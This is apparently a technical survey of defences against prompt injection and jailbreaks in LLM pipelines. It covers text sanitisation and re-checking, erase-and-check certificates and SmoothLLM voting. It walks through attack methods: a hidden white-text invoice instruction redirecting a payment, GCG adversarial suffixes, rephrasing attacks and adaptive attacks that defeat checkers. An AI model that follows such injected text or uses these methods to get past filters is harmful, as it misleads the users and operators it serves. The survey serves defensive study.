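# Certified and verified neutralisation of text in LLM pipelines: what checking a rewritten input again can and cannot guarantee

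## What it means to neutralise a text and check it again

A large language model (LLM) responds to all the text it receives, and in most applications some of that text comes from people the operator has no reason to trust, such as email senders, web page owners and contributors to a code repository. Developers therefore often clean the text before the model reads it. Neutralisation, which most papers call sanitisation, means deleting, masking, escaping or rephrasing parts of an untrusted text so that it no longer steers the model. Some systems then check the cleaned text before passing it on, and developers may be tempted to call text that passes "verified" or "certified". How far such a label can be trusted depends on what the check looks for and on what anyone has proved or measured about the check.

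### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Neutralisation mostly has to deal with prompt injection, in which somebody places text in content that a model will read and the model then follows that person's instructions instead of the user's. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to a missing separation of privileges. An ordinary program has separate channels for different inputs. An LLM agent, meaning a model that can call tools such as a mail client or a payment system, keeps the developer's system prompt, the user's request and the tools' output in a single context. Delimiters mark the boundaries between them, but the model processes the whole context as one sequence, and text from outside can imitate text from the user.

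In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to get content that the model would otherwise refuse to produce. Wang and colleagues leave jailbreak papers out of their survey, and the difference between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters for neutralisation. An injected email appears alongside a trusted request, so a defence can check whether a sentence in the email belongs there. A jailbreak has no trusted part to compare with, so a defence can instead break the disguise, for instance by damaging a string of odd characters at the end of the prompt. The model may then refuse the undisguised request.

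Any claim about either attack needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can change, know and try. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) assumes a strong attacker, who knows the system prompt and the model's parameters, can put text anywhere in an outside document, and can refine that text by trial and error, but cannot edit the system prompt.

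### The pipeline

Suppose a firm lets an assistant handle its supplier mail, and an employee tells it to read today's invoices and schedule the payments. One email contains an invoice number, an amount, a due date and the supplier's usual bank account, account A. It also contains an instruction to pay account B, written in white text on a white background so that no human reader will notice it, but the model reads it like any other line. That instruction is the payload, the part of the text that produces the effect the attacker wants.

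With a defence in place, the email goes through four steps.

1. The untrusted text x arrives: the email, exactly as the mail tool returned it.
2. A rewriter N, which can be a set of rules or another model, turns x into N(x).
3. A checker V reads N(x) and accepts or rejects it. Running V on the rewritten text, as well as or instead of the original, is re-verification.
4. If V accepts, the main model M receives the user's request u together with N(x), and answers or acts.

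In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the undefended version as a model applied to I ⊕ C, where I is the instruction, C is the document, and ⊕ joins two strings end to end. In the notation above, a defence replaces M(u ⊕ x) with M(u ⊕ N(x)). The problem is that ⊕ keeps no reliable record of who wrote which part.

On the invoice, the four operations open to N look like this:

- Delete: the white line goes and the rest of the email stays.
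- Mask: a marker such as [REMOVED] stands where the line stood.
- Escape: the character `<` becomes `&lt;`, so that a forged closing tag in the email cannot end the block of untrusted text early.
- Rephrase: "Pay account B" becomes "The email asks for payment to account B."

Deleting and masking both require a decision about what to remove. *CommandSans*, a sanitiser for AI agents, avoids the hardest part of that decision, defining malice, by deleting every instruction addressed to an AI system, hostile or not. Geng and colleagues tell an auxiliary model to follow any instructions in the document, let it generate a single token, and check which words of the document received the most attention (the weights with which a model draws on its input). Their system then removes runs of heavily weighted words, which are probably instructions. The more effective an injected command is, the more attention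 it receives.

Escaping comes from web security, where it relies on a fixed grammar. In a web page, `<` opens a tag, so encoding it, as OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends for text between ordinary tags, stops the text from opening one. English has no character that opens a command. Geng and colleagues draw a comparison with the filters that protect databases and point out that a prompt has no clear line between instruction and data, so the rewriter has to work out what a sentence is for. Escaping still protects the format of a prompt. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) audited 11 agents that load "skills" (files of instructions that extend what an agent can do). Four of the agents escape a skill's name and description to keep a stray tag from breaking the system prompt, which the audit classes as structural protection, not content filtering. The body of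 the skill file, where an attacker has the most room, reached sensitive operations without adequate filtering.

Rejecting the whole email would be simpler than neutralising it and checking it again. The standard objection, given by Datta and colleagues, is that a system that discards a 50-page financial report because of one planted sentence is useless for that report. Usefulness is usually measured as utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the defence on. Rejecting whole texts is still common. Of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues collected, only six describe defences that work on segments of a text or anything finer.

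### Why the rewritten text needs its own check

Checking only x tests a text that M never receives. This would be harmless if N were reliable, but N can fail in several ways.

The simplest failure is that the rewriter misses injected text. If the attacker planted two lines and the rewriter removes one, N(x) still contains an attack. This is more likely in long documents, because the injected part is a tiny fraction of the whole. Geng and colleagues found that even leading detectors could not accurately tell which long documents contained an injection.

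When N is itself a language model, the attacker can also target N. Datta and colleagues report that models asked to paraphrase an injected text frequently carry out the injected task during the rewriting. In the invoice example, the rewriter could follow the instruction "pay account B" by putting B into the account field, drop the white line, and return a clean invoice with the wrong account number. Some designs therefore plant a canary, a known dummy instruction that the rewriter should remove; if it survives, the rewrite has failed. One such design is Soft Instruction Control, the rewrite-and-check loop in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). Datta and colleagues instead avoid generating text. Their system uses a small model that only scores whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, and deletes the sentences that do not fit the user's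 request. Such a scorer cannot execute a command, but an attacker can still search for text that it scores wrongly, and Datta and colleagues test for that too.

Finally, rewriting can create a new problem. This risk has long been known in web security. MITRE's *CWE-182*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes filters that reduce data to an unsafe value. One such filter was meant to stop attackers from using the string `../` to get out of a folder, but it turned the input `.../...//` into `../`. Similarly, in prose, removing "never" from the fraud warning "never pay account B" turns it into an order to pay.

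Some re-checks test something other than safety. *CodeSentinel* (2026), a defence for coding assistants, parses the rewritten code again and rejects edits that break its syntax. This check would miss a misleading variable name that survived the cleaning, because the code would still parse.

Other designs have no second check. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), a trial model reads a tool's output, and the system checks whether this triggers a further tool call. If it does, one option is to have the model remove the segments responsible and return the rest to the agent. The procedure's three steps do not include a second trial of the remaining text. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reproduces a sanitiser prompt that asks a model to remove possible injections and return "the safe prompt". The prompt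 includes no test of the result, so calling it safe assumes that the model followed its instructions.

### When the check fails

If V rejects N(x), the pipeline can halt, try again, or pass the text on with a warning.

Halting is the cautious choice, but it still allows a less harmful attack, because anyone who can write an email that the rewriter cannot clean can stop the firm's payments for the day. Wang and colleagues found no defence in their collection that protects availability. A milder form of halting rejects only the document that cannot be cleaned and returns an error to the agent, which can then process the other invoices.

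Trying again means computing N(N(x)) and checking the result. Each round gives the rewriter another chance to remove what it missed, but also gives the checker another chance to wrongly accept the text. Suppose no rewrite removes the payload, and V wrongly accepts with probability p in each round, independently. The probability that the payload gets through within k rounds is then 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 14% for p = 5% and three rounds. A retry loop therefore helps if the rewriter makes real progress between rounds, and otherwise makes the payload more likely to get through.

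A warning leaves the decision with M. It may help, but M is the component whose weakness made the defence necessary.

### Four claims behind "certified" and "verified"

Papers use "certified" and "verified" for at least four different claims. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses "certified" only for provable guarantees, which it distinguishes from empirical defences. In other papers, "certified" is a verdict on a single answer.

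The strongest is a theorem over a set of inputs. It has the form "for every x in the set S, property P holds", under stated assumptions, and it covers inputs that nobody has ever tried. Erase-and-check, which runs a checker on every shortened copy of a prompt, yields a certificate in this sense. Everything then turns on what S and P are. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, show how far S can be from anything a user would recognise. They study guardrail classifiers, which are checkers in the sense used above. Such a classifier encodes a text as a vector h and gives it the score σ(w·h + b), where w and b are fixed weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Scores above a threshold τ count as harmful. They took the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts and drew boxes around them, each with a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ along every axis i. The lowest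 score anywhere in a box comes from

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

and because σ only ever rises, σ(z_min) > τ proves that the classifier flags every point in the box. The mathematics is exact and cheap. Every arrangement of boxes failed the test, on all three classifiers that they had trained (from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B), although the classifiers looked good on ordinary metrics. The failing points are vectors, which Kezins and colleagues cannot turn back into sentences. The guarantee is missing, then, and whether an actual text slips through the hole remains open. Had the boxes passed, the theorem would still have been about vectors in boxes.

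A probability bound is weaker, and its meaning depends on where the randomness comes from. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) studies SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt, so the randomness comes from the defence itself. The bound assumes that changing at least k characters of the attacker's string breaks the jailbreak with probability at least 1 − ε, and that the attacker cannot see the random seeds. Kezins and colleagues also offer a probabilistic certificate, but theirs treats the inputs as random. They fit a mixture of bell curves to the harmful vectors and compute how likely a vector drawn from it is to score above the threshold. At the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error, certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. However, an attacker looks for the part of the distribution that the classifier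 gets wrong instead of drawing from it at random, so this kind of bound is more informative about average traffic than about an attacker.

A success rate on a test set makes a defence only empirically verified. Kezins and colleagues write that red-teaming (attacking a system in order to test it) establishes "only the absence of attacks tried". The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached. It is useful but depends heavily on the choice of attacks and on what counts as success. Datta and colleagues report rates near zero for their own system. They also re-tested SecAlign, a method that trains the model itself to resist injections, and counted the injected task as done if it appeared anywhere in the answer, not only at the beginning. They found attack success rates of about 38% and 22% for two simple types of attack. Wang and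 colleagues observe that 14 of 37 attack papers use automated search for payloads, while defences are mostly tested against hand-written templates. Sample size also matters, since even with no successes in 300 independent attempts, the true rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence.

The weakest claim is that one text passed one check in one run. A proof can support this claim without widening its scope. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a preprint from the company Ascendr, proposes attaching a card to each answer, with "Certified" as one of four possible verdicts. Proof software checks the computations behind the card. This is computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given the pipeline's inputs. Some of those inputs are themselves a model's judgements, for example on whether a passage supports a claim. The paper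 distinguishes this from semantic verification, which would show that an answer is right about the world and which it does not attempt.

### From "V accepts" to "M is safe"

When the invoice goes through the pipeline, the rewriter changes the white line to "The supplier asks for payment to account B." The checker, a model asked whether the text contains instructions to an AI system, correctly finds none and accepts it. The main model has been asked to schedule payments, and the email names two accounts, one of them in what looks like an update. It pays account B. The attacker gets the money even though every component met its specification. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, has a rule for this case. Its sanitiser replaces any claim that a payee's account has changed, as well as text that addresses the agent.

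"V accepts N(x)" is a fact about V, but the operator wants to know that M does nothing the attacker chose when given N(x) in this context. That follows from V's acceptance only if all of the following conditions hold.

1. M receives the very string that V accepted. OWASP warns web developers that modifying content after sanitising it can void the protection, and the same goes for a pipeline that decodes, translates or merges text after the check.
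2. The property that V tests is broad enough to exclude the harm. On the invoice, "contains no instruction" was too narrow.
3. V is right about this text, even if the attacker wrote it with V in mind. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence, or with feedback from it, is an adaptive attack. Datta and colleagues report that one such attack beat DataSentinel 100% of the time. DataSentinel is a checker that gives a model a trivial task alongside the suspect text and watches whether the task still gets done.
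4. The text is as harmless in M's context as it was in V's. V may have read the email alone, whereas M reads it next to the user's request and perhaps nine other emails. Wang and colleagues stress tasks in which the user authorises the agent to act on what it finds, such as a configuration file. In those tasks the same sentence can be a legitimate instruction or an attack, and the words alone do not settle which.
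5. M has not already taken in the original. *CausalArmor* (2026), which cleans a document only after the agent has proposed a suspicious action, notes that cleaning is often insufficient because the agent's earlier reasoning may have absorbed the injected instruction. It masks that reasoning too.
6. The attacker has no other way in. Text can also reach M through its training data or through a database that it searches, and a check on today's email covers neither.

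An attack test on the whole system tests every item on the list at once, because it measures what M finally does, but it covers only the attacks that someone ran. A proof about V can hold even for attacks that nobody has thought of, but it covers nothing beyond the third item.

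## Erase-and-check: a guarantee from checking every shortened copy

Many defences against jailbreaks rely on quirks of current attacks and stop working when the attacks change. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, a procedure that comes with a proof, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. They describe it as the first framework with a certificate against adversarial prompts.

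Erase-and-check was designed with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in mind, an attack that Zou and colleagues had published earlier the same year. GCG takes a request that a model would refuse and searches for a string of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) that gets the model to comply when added after the request. The string tends to be gibberish, so a filter can look for improbable text, but other attacks produce strings that read naturally and get past such filters. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, aimed a search at the whole defended system, including the filter. The search succeeded in 99.3% of attempts against Llama-3-8B behind a filter for improbable text.

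The erase-and-check guarantee applies to any added string short enough to delete, regardless of what the string looks like. Researchers have since extended certificates to edits other than additions and begun to examine the filters these certificates depend on.

### The procedure and its proof

The procedure uses a safety filter, which labels a text as harmful or not, and a limit d on how many tokens it deletes. The simplest version, which handles text added at the end, works as follows.

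1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what is left. Do the same with the last two tokens deleted, then the last three, and so on up to d.
3. If the filter flags any of these d + 1 texts, label the prompt harmful. Otherwise label it safe.

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and appends six tokens of gibberish, and d is 10. The gibberish causes the filter to miss the request in the full prompt, and perhaps also in the copies that still contain one to five of the added tokens. The copy with six tokens deleted is the plain request for a phishing email. If the filter recognises that request, the procedure rejects the prompt. The four remaining copies are missing part of the request itself, but their results can't reverse the rejection.

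For the general statement, let P be a harmful prompt and α the string that the attacker appends, with length |α|. Let F(P) be 1 if the filter flags P and 0 if not, and let EC be the verdict of the whole procedure on the same scale. The claim is that

EC(P + α) ≥ F(P) for every α with |α| ≤ d.

The guarantee holds because the procedure checks copies of P + α with 0, 1, 2, …, d tokens deleted from the end. Since |α| is at most d, one of these copies is P. If the filter flags P, the procedure therefore flags P + α. If the filter does not flag P, the right-hand side is 0 and there is nothing to prove.

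Averaging over a set of harmful prompts gives the theorem that Kumar and colleagues state, which is that the procedure's accuracy under attack is at least as high as the filter's accuracy on the clean prompts. The theorem also holds for a filter that answers partly at random, with probabilities replacing the zeros and ones.

The right-hand side does not depend on α, so computing the guarantee requires no attack. One runs the filter on plain harmful requests and counts how many it flags. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10^89 suffixes of length 20, and 21 runs of the filter per prompt are enough to cover all of them.

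Erase-and-check labels a prompt harmful if even one shortened copy is flagged. Kumar and colleagues compare this rule with a majority vote over the same copies. An attacker can defeat a majority vote by corrupting half of the copies, so with d = 20 the vote cannot guarantee anything against suffixes longer than 10 tokens, whereas the single-flag rule covers all 20. The drawback is that one mistaken flag is enough to reject a harmless prompt. Kumar and colleagues offer no guarantee for harmless prompts, on the grounds that users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. This is reasonable for jailbreaks but less so for email, where an outsider may want a message rejected.

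### Text added in other places, and what it costs

An attacker need not put the extra text at the end. In what Kumar and colleagues call insertion, the attacker places one unbroken block of up to d tokens anywhere in the prompt, and the procedure responds by deleting every possible block of up to d tokens in turn. In infusion, the attacker scatters up to d tokens wherever they like, and the procedure deletes every possible set of up to d tokens. The proof carries over unchanged, because one of the deletions always removes exactly the attacker's tokens. The number of copies changes enormously, though. For a prompt that is n = 100 tokens long on arrival and d = 20, the arithmetic is this:

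| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Texts to check | For n = 100, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end (suffix) | d + 1 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere (insertion) | about n × d | about 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere (infusion) | all sets of up to d tokens | more than 10^20 |

The exact count for one block is 1,811, since a block cannot run past the end of the prompt. Allowing two separate blocks raises the count above a million. For scattered tokens, a machine that ran the filter a million times per second would need more than 20 million years to check every copy.

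Checking for scattered tokens becomes slow after only a few tokens. With a small, fast filter on a single A100 graphics processor, it took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six, on prompts that were mostly under 30 tokens long. The theorem holds for infusion at any d, but the procedure is impractical for more than a handful of tokens. In 2023 this limit mattered little in practice, because Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, and the known automated attacks added a suffix or a block.

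### Results on harmful and safe prompts

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. One was Llama 2, Meta's general-purpose language model, which they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a public set of 520 requests for things like malware and fraud. They had ChatGPT write 520 safe prompts on topics such as supply and demand or the life of Marie Curie. They used 400 prompts of each kind to train and tune DistilBERT and kept 120 of each for testing.

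Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 harmful prompts, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 in its test set. By the theorem, these are also the certified accuracies when an attacker adds up to d tokens, whether as a suffix, as a block or scattered through the prompt. For comparison, Zou and colleagues found that a 20-token suffix could reduce GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%.

Kumar and colleagues estimated the Llama 2 figure from 60,000 draws, which makes it precise to within a percentage point, but all the draws came from the same 520 prompts. The DistilBERT figure comes from 120 prompts in the same collection as the model's training data. It missed none of them, but even for prompts of exactly that kind, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5% at 95% confidence.

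High certified accuracy on harmful prompts is easy to get, since a filter that flags everything achieves 100%. Certified accuracy also stays the same however large d becomes, so the only drawbacks of a larger d are a longer running time and more harmless prompts rejected.

In suffix mode with d = 20, the procedure correctly passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. These rates were measured in tests and are not guaranteed. High rates are also harder to maintain as the number of copies grows, because each copy gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless copy in a thousand, independently each time, 21 copies would produce a false alarm for about 2% of prompts and 2,000 copies for about 86%. Real copies overlap, so the errors cluster and the true rate is lower, but the effect is visible in the experiments. Llama 2's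 accuracy on safe prompts fell faster in insertion mode, where Kumar and colleagues stopped at d = 12.

DistilBERT did better, at 98.3% in insertion mode even with d = 30, probably because its training included shortened copies of safe prompts labelled "safe", so it learned not to flag fragments as harmful. Llama 2 was instructed to answer "not harmful" whenever a request was too short or incomplete to judge.

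The prompts in both sets were only 8 to 33 tokens long, and the safe ones averaged under 15. A 15-token prompt has 14 non-empty shortened copies, so setting d = 20 gave a typical safe prompt fewer than 20 meaningful checks. These experiments cannot establish how often the procedure would reject a harmless page of text.

Other groups have since run erase-and-check against their own attacks. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests, used an erase length of 20 and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the filter. Their strongest attack combined a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search. With erase-and-check in place, its success rate fell on all four models:

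| Model | No defence | With erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 89% | 24% |
| Llama-2 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 10% |

Chao and colleagues compared three defences by reusing attack strings found on undefended models, and judged erase-and-check the most solid. They note that an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better.

The GCG attack appends a suffix, which is the case the theorem was designed for, yet 17% of its attempts on Vicuna succeeded against erase-and-check, down from 80% with no defence. With a simple filter for improbable text, the figure was 3%. Chao and colleagues do not explain this. One possible explanation is that erase-and-check's filter, Llama Guard, may have missed some of the plain requests, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. In a separate comparison, Llama Guard missed 60.9% of harmful exchanges. Another is that models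 split text into tokens differently, so a suffix that was 20 tokens long for the attacked model could be longer for Llama Guard.

*SecurityLingua* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, tested a version of erase-and-check that samples 20 copies per query. This version used about 9,000 extra tokens per query and added 4.2 seconds when the checks ran one after another, or 0.88 seconds when they ran in parallel. It refused an average of 3.8% of standard benchmark questions put to GPT-4.

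### Cheaper variants that lose the certificate

The proof depends on checking the copy that lacks exactly the attacker's tokens. Kumar and colleagues also offer three faster variants, each of which can skip that copy.

RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened copies. If it samples 30% of them, it has a 30% chance of including the copy that contains exactly the harmful request, so the argument above guarantees a detection rate of only 30% of the filter's accuracy. In tests, RandEC did far better, catching more than 90% of prompts with adversarial suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in under 0.03 seconds each. This is presumably because the filter often also flags neighbouring copies, which have a few gibberish tokens left over or a word of the request missing.

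GreedyEC deletes one token at a time, each time choosing the deletion that most increases the filter's score for "harmful", and stops as soon as the filter flags the result. After nine rounds it caught over 94% of the attacked prompts, while mislabelling fewer than 4% of safe ones. Nine rounds can delete only nine tokens, so GreedyEC cannot remove a whole 20-token suffix and check the original request alone. It succeeds by deleting enough of the suffix that the filter flags what remains, and this isn't guaranteed to work on other suffixes.

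GradEC treats the choice of deletions as a continuous optimisation problem. It gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights using the filter's gradients, and periodically rounds them to see whether the filter flags the result. It caught 76% after 100 steps. The optimiser can miss the right set of deletions, so a failed search does not show that none exists.

The tests used a version of GCG that searched for suffixes to fool the DistilBERT filter. Without erasure, the filter caught none of the prompts with 20-token suffixes. But the attack targeted only the filter. A harder test would search for suffixes that still fool the filter after some of their tokens are erased. Only the full procedure has a proven guarantee against such an attack.

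### What the certificate covers

The theorem shows that adding tokens cannot hide a prompt that the filter would have flagged without them, but it counts a prompt as harmful only if the filter flags it. The Llama 2 filter misses 8% of plain harmful requests, and an attacker making one of those requests does not need a suffix to get past it.

Any gap in the filter is therefore a gap in the certificate, so the vector-level gaps that Kezins and colleagues proved to exist are relevant here. They did not test the filters used for erase-and-check, but a DistilBERT filter belongs to the same broad family, and nobody has given a comparable proof for it.

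The certificate also covers only edits that add text. Suppose the user replaces one word of the phishing request with a synonym. Deleting tokens can't restore the original word, so no shortened copy equals the original request. The filter may still flag the new wording, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

Kumar and colleagues left changes to the harmful prompt itself for future work. Chen and colleagues addressed part of this problem with certificates that cover token replacement. They use randomised smoothing, in which the filter's verdict is an average over many randomly altered copies. For a filter built on GPT-4o, they certified an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. For one built on Llama-3-8B, they certified an average of 6.41 replacements within a reserved region at the end. These smaller numbers measure a different kind of guarantee from d = 20, because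 replacing a token destroys part of the original prompt, while appending leaves it intact.

A jailbreak that rewords the whole request, or wraps it in a story, is even further outside the set. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 such prompts on six open-weight models. The average attack success rate was 13.33% with no defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check. The erase-and-check rate was the same whether the procedure deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (198 tokens on average at the 50% setting). Pratap and colleagues had predicted this from the theorem, because when the harm is in the meaning of the whole text, there is no appended string to delete.

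The prediction is sound, but there is some reason to doubt the figures. On DeepSeek-r1, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% with the defence on. A procedure that only rejects prompts cannot make a model comply more often, so either the model's answers varied between runs or the implementation did something other than reject prompts. Pratap and colleagues also describe the method at one point as a majority vote, and they count 91 successful jailbreaks among records in which every shortened copy was unsafe. If "unsafe" there means that the filter flagged the copy, the original procedure would have rejected all 91.

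Chao and colleagues found the opposite pattern with rewritten requests. In one of their attacks, PAIR, a second language model keeps rephrasing the request until the target complies. Its success rate on Vicuna fell from 69% to 0% with erase-and-check in place. The certificate does not cover this attack either, so Llama Guard must have recognised the rephrased requests, in full or in some shortened form. The comparison did not include Llama Guard by itself, so the results don't show whether the erasing helped. The two studies used different prompts and models, but in both, the outcome outside the certified set depended on the filter.

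The set also includes prompts in which the added text makes a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues observe that 20 tokens can be enough to do this, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Suppose a trainer writes, "Draft an email that tricks staff into giving up their passwords, then mark every warning sign for our security course." Erasing the end leaves a plain request for a phishing email. If the filter flags that request, erase-and-check has to reject the trainer's prompt. This follows from the theorem, which makes no exception for benign endings.

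How often this happens depends on the prompts a system receives, and questions about Marie Curie are a poor test. Chao and colleagues used 100 harmless requests on the same topics as their harmful ones and found that the defences did not substantially increase refusals, though they call the test a simple sanity check.

### Injected documents and rewritten text

The theorem assumes a harmful prompt P that the filter already recognises. This is often realistic for a jailbreak, since the user wants an answer to a particular request and may be unwilling to change it much. An injected document is different because the attacker may have written the whole passage. If the white line in the invoice email is an obvious command with a few tokens of disguise around it, and the filter detects commands, then deleting the disguise exposes the command and the guarantee applies. But the attacker could instead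 write the line as an ordinary remark about the supplier's bank details, and then deleting tokens may never leave text that the filter recognises as harmful.

Long documents are a further obstacle. Checking a 3,000-token report for a single inserted block of up to 20 tokens takes about 60,000 runs of the filter, each on nearly the whole report. With this many copies, erase-and-check would reject a large share of harmless reports even if the filter very rarely raised a false alarm on any one copy.

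Erase-and-check also produces no cleaned text. Only the filter receives the shortened copies, and the main model receives either the unchanged prompt or nothing. In the pipeline's notation, the procedure is a checker V with no rewriter N. Forwarding a copy that the filter did not flag would turn the procedure into a rewriter, but the theorem does not guarantee that any copy is safe to forward. It guarantees only that the copies will include a recognisably harmful text.

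Erase-and-check could still serve as the re-check after some other rewriter has produced N(x). It would then be guaranteed to reject N(x) if N(x) consists of text the filter flags plus at most d added tokens. But if the rewriter has paraphrased the payload into wording the filter accepts, deleting tokens from N(x) cannot recover the original wording.

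## SmoothLLM: a probability guarantee from voting over altered copies

Paraphrasing can destroy a payload as well as hide it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, showed this for suffixes found with GCG. They had ChatGPT paraphrase each attacked prompt before one of three models read it, and counted how often the attack succeeded:

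| Model | With suffix | With suffix, then paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

After paraphrasing, Vicuna and Guanaco complied with harmful requests carrying an adversarial suffix about as often as with plain harmful requests. Alpaca complied with nearly every plain harmful request, so removing the suffix made little difference. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Using Llama 2 as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string. An attacker who knows the paraphraser can therefore get a payload through it.

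A single paraphrase comes with no guarantee. The following month, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed altering several copies of the prompt and taking a vote in *SmoothLLM*. They derived a formula for the probability that the vote stops an attack.

### How the vote works

SmoothLLM handles a prompt in four steps. N is the number of copies here, not the rewriter from the pipeline's notation.

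1. Make N copies of the prompt and alter a random q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the main model on every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer as jailbroken or not. The judge can be another model or a list of phrases typical of refusals.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbroken, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the others.

A swap alters the prompt by replacing randomly chosen characters with random ones. A patch overwrites one unbroken stretch of characters, and an insertion adds extra ones. All three apply to the whole prompt, because the defender does not know whether there is a suffix or where it begins.

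In the phishing example, swaps might turn "phishing email" into "phi#hing emaiR", which a model can still read. Similar swaps in the gibberish suffix usually stop it from working, so the model refuses. Robey and colleagues found that changing a small percentage of the characters in a GCG suffix often cut the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten.

Step 4 can return a harmful answer even after the judge has labelled it harmful. An operator who trusted the judge could withhold such answers, but the guarantee doesn't rely on withholding them.

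### The assumption and the formula

The guarantee depends on how easily the suffix breaks. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters have changed, and succeeds whenever fewer have. Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. SmoothLLM alters the copies independently, so the number of safe answers behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The defence success probability (DSP) is

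DSP = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The sum starts at half of N, rounded up, because a tie counts as safe.

With N = 5, at least three copies have to be safe. If α = 0.8, the probability of this is 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, or about 0.94. If α = 0.4, it is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010, or about 0.32, which is lower than the 0.4 for a single copy. As the number of copies grows, the probability approaches 1 if α is above one half and 0 if α is below it.

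N = 2 is an exception because the tie rule means the attack must succeed on both copies, so α = 0.4 gives a 0.64 probability of blocking it. In tests with 10% of characters swapped, using two copies reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%.

The value of α depends on how many of the random changes land on the suffix. If a prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and SmoothLLM alters M of them, the probability that exactly i changes land on the suffix is

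C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Summing this over every i from k upwards gives α, apart from a small correction for replacements that pick the same character again. Robey and colleagues write C(M, i) where the count should be C(m_S, i). *Towards Realistic Guarantees* gives the correct count, and the error does not affect the voting formula.

For a prompt of 168 characters with a 96-character suffix, the averages for the attacks on Llama 2, the corrected formula gives these values:

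| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | Share of characters altered (q) | One copy is safe (α) | Vote of ten copies succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 51% | 66% |
| 5 | 10% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 5% | 1% | about 0% |
| 8 | 10% | 79% | 99% |

At q = 5%, SmoothLLM alters only eight characters, so a suffix that takes eight changes to break will still work unless all eight altered characters are in the suffix.

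Robey and colleagues describe k-instability as a simplifying assumption. The proof ignores the changes that SmoothLLM makes to the request itself, and it assumes that the model refuses once the suffix is broken, which Alpaca mostly would not do. Taken literally, k-instability fails whenever a second working suffix of the same length exists, since the two suffixes would usually differ in far more than k places.

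A bigger limitation is that SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes the attacker's suffix breaks easily, and the attacker chooses the suffix. Erase-and-check depends instead on a filter recognising plain harmful requests, which a defender can measure in advance. Smoothing originated in image classifiers, where it does not have this weakness. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that random noise gives image classifiers a radius within which no change to the image can alter the verdict. The mathematics relies on continuous inputs, so it does not carry over directly to text, which consists of separate tokens.

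### Brittle strings and fluent persuasion

The assumption suits GCG because its search doesn't reward a string for still working after a typo. With swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2.

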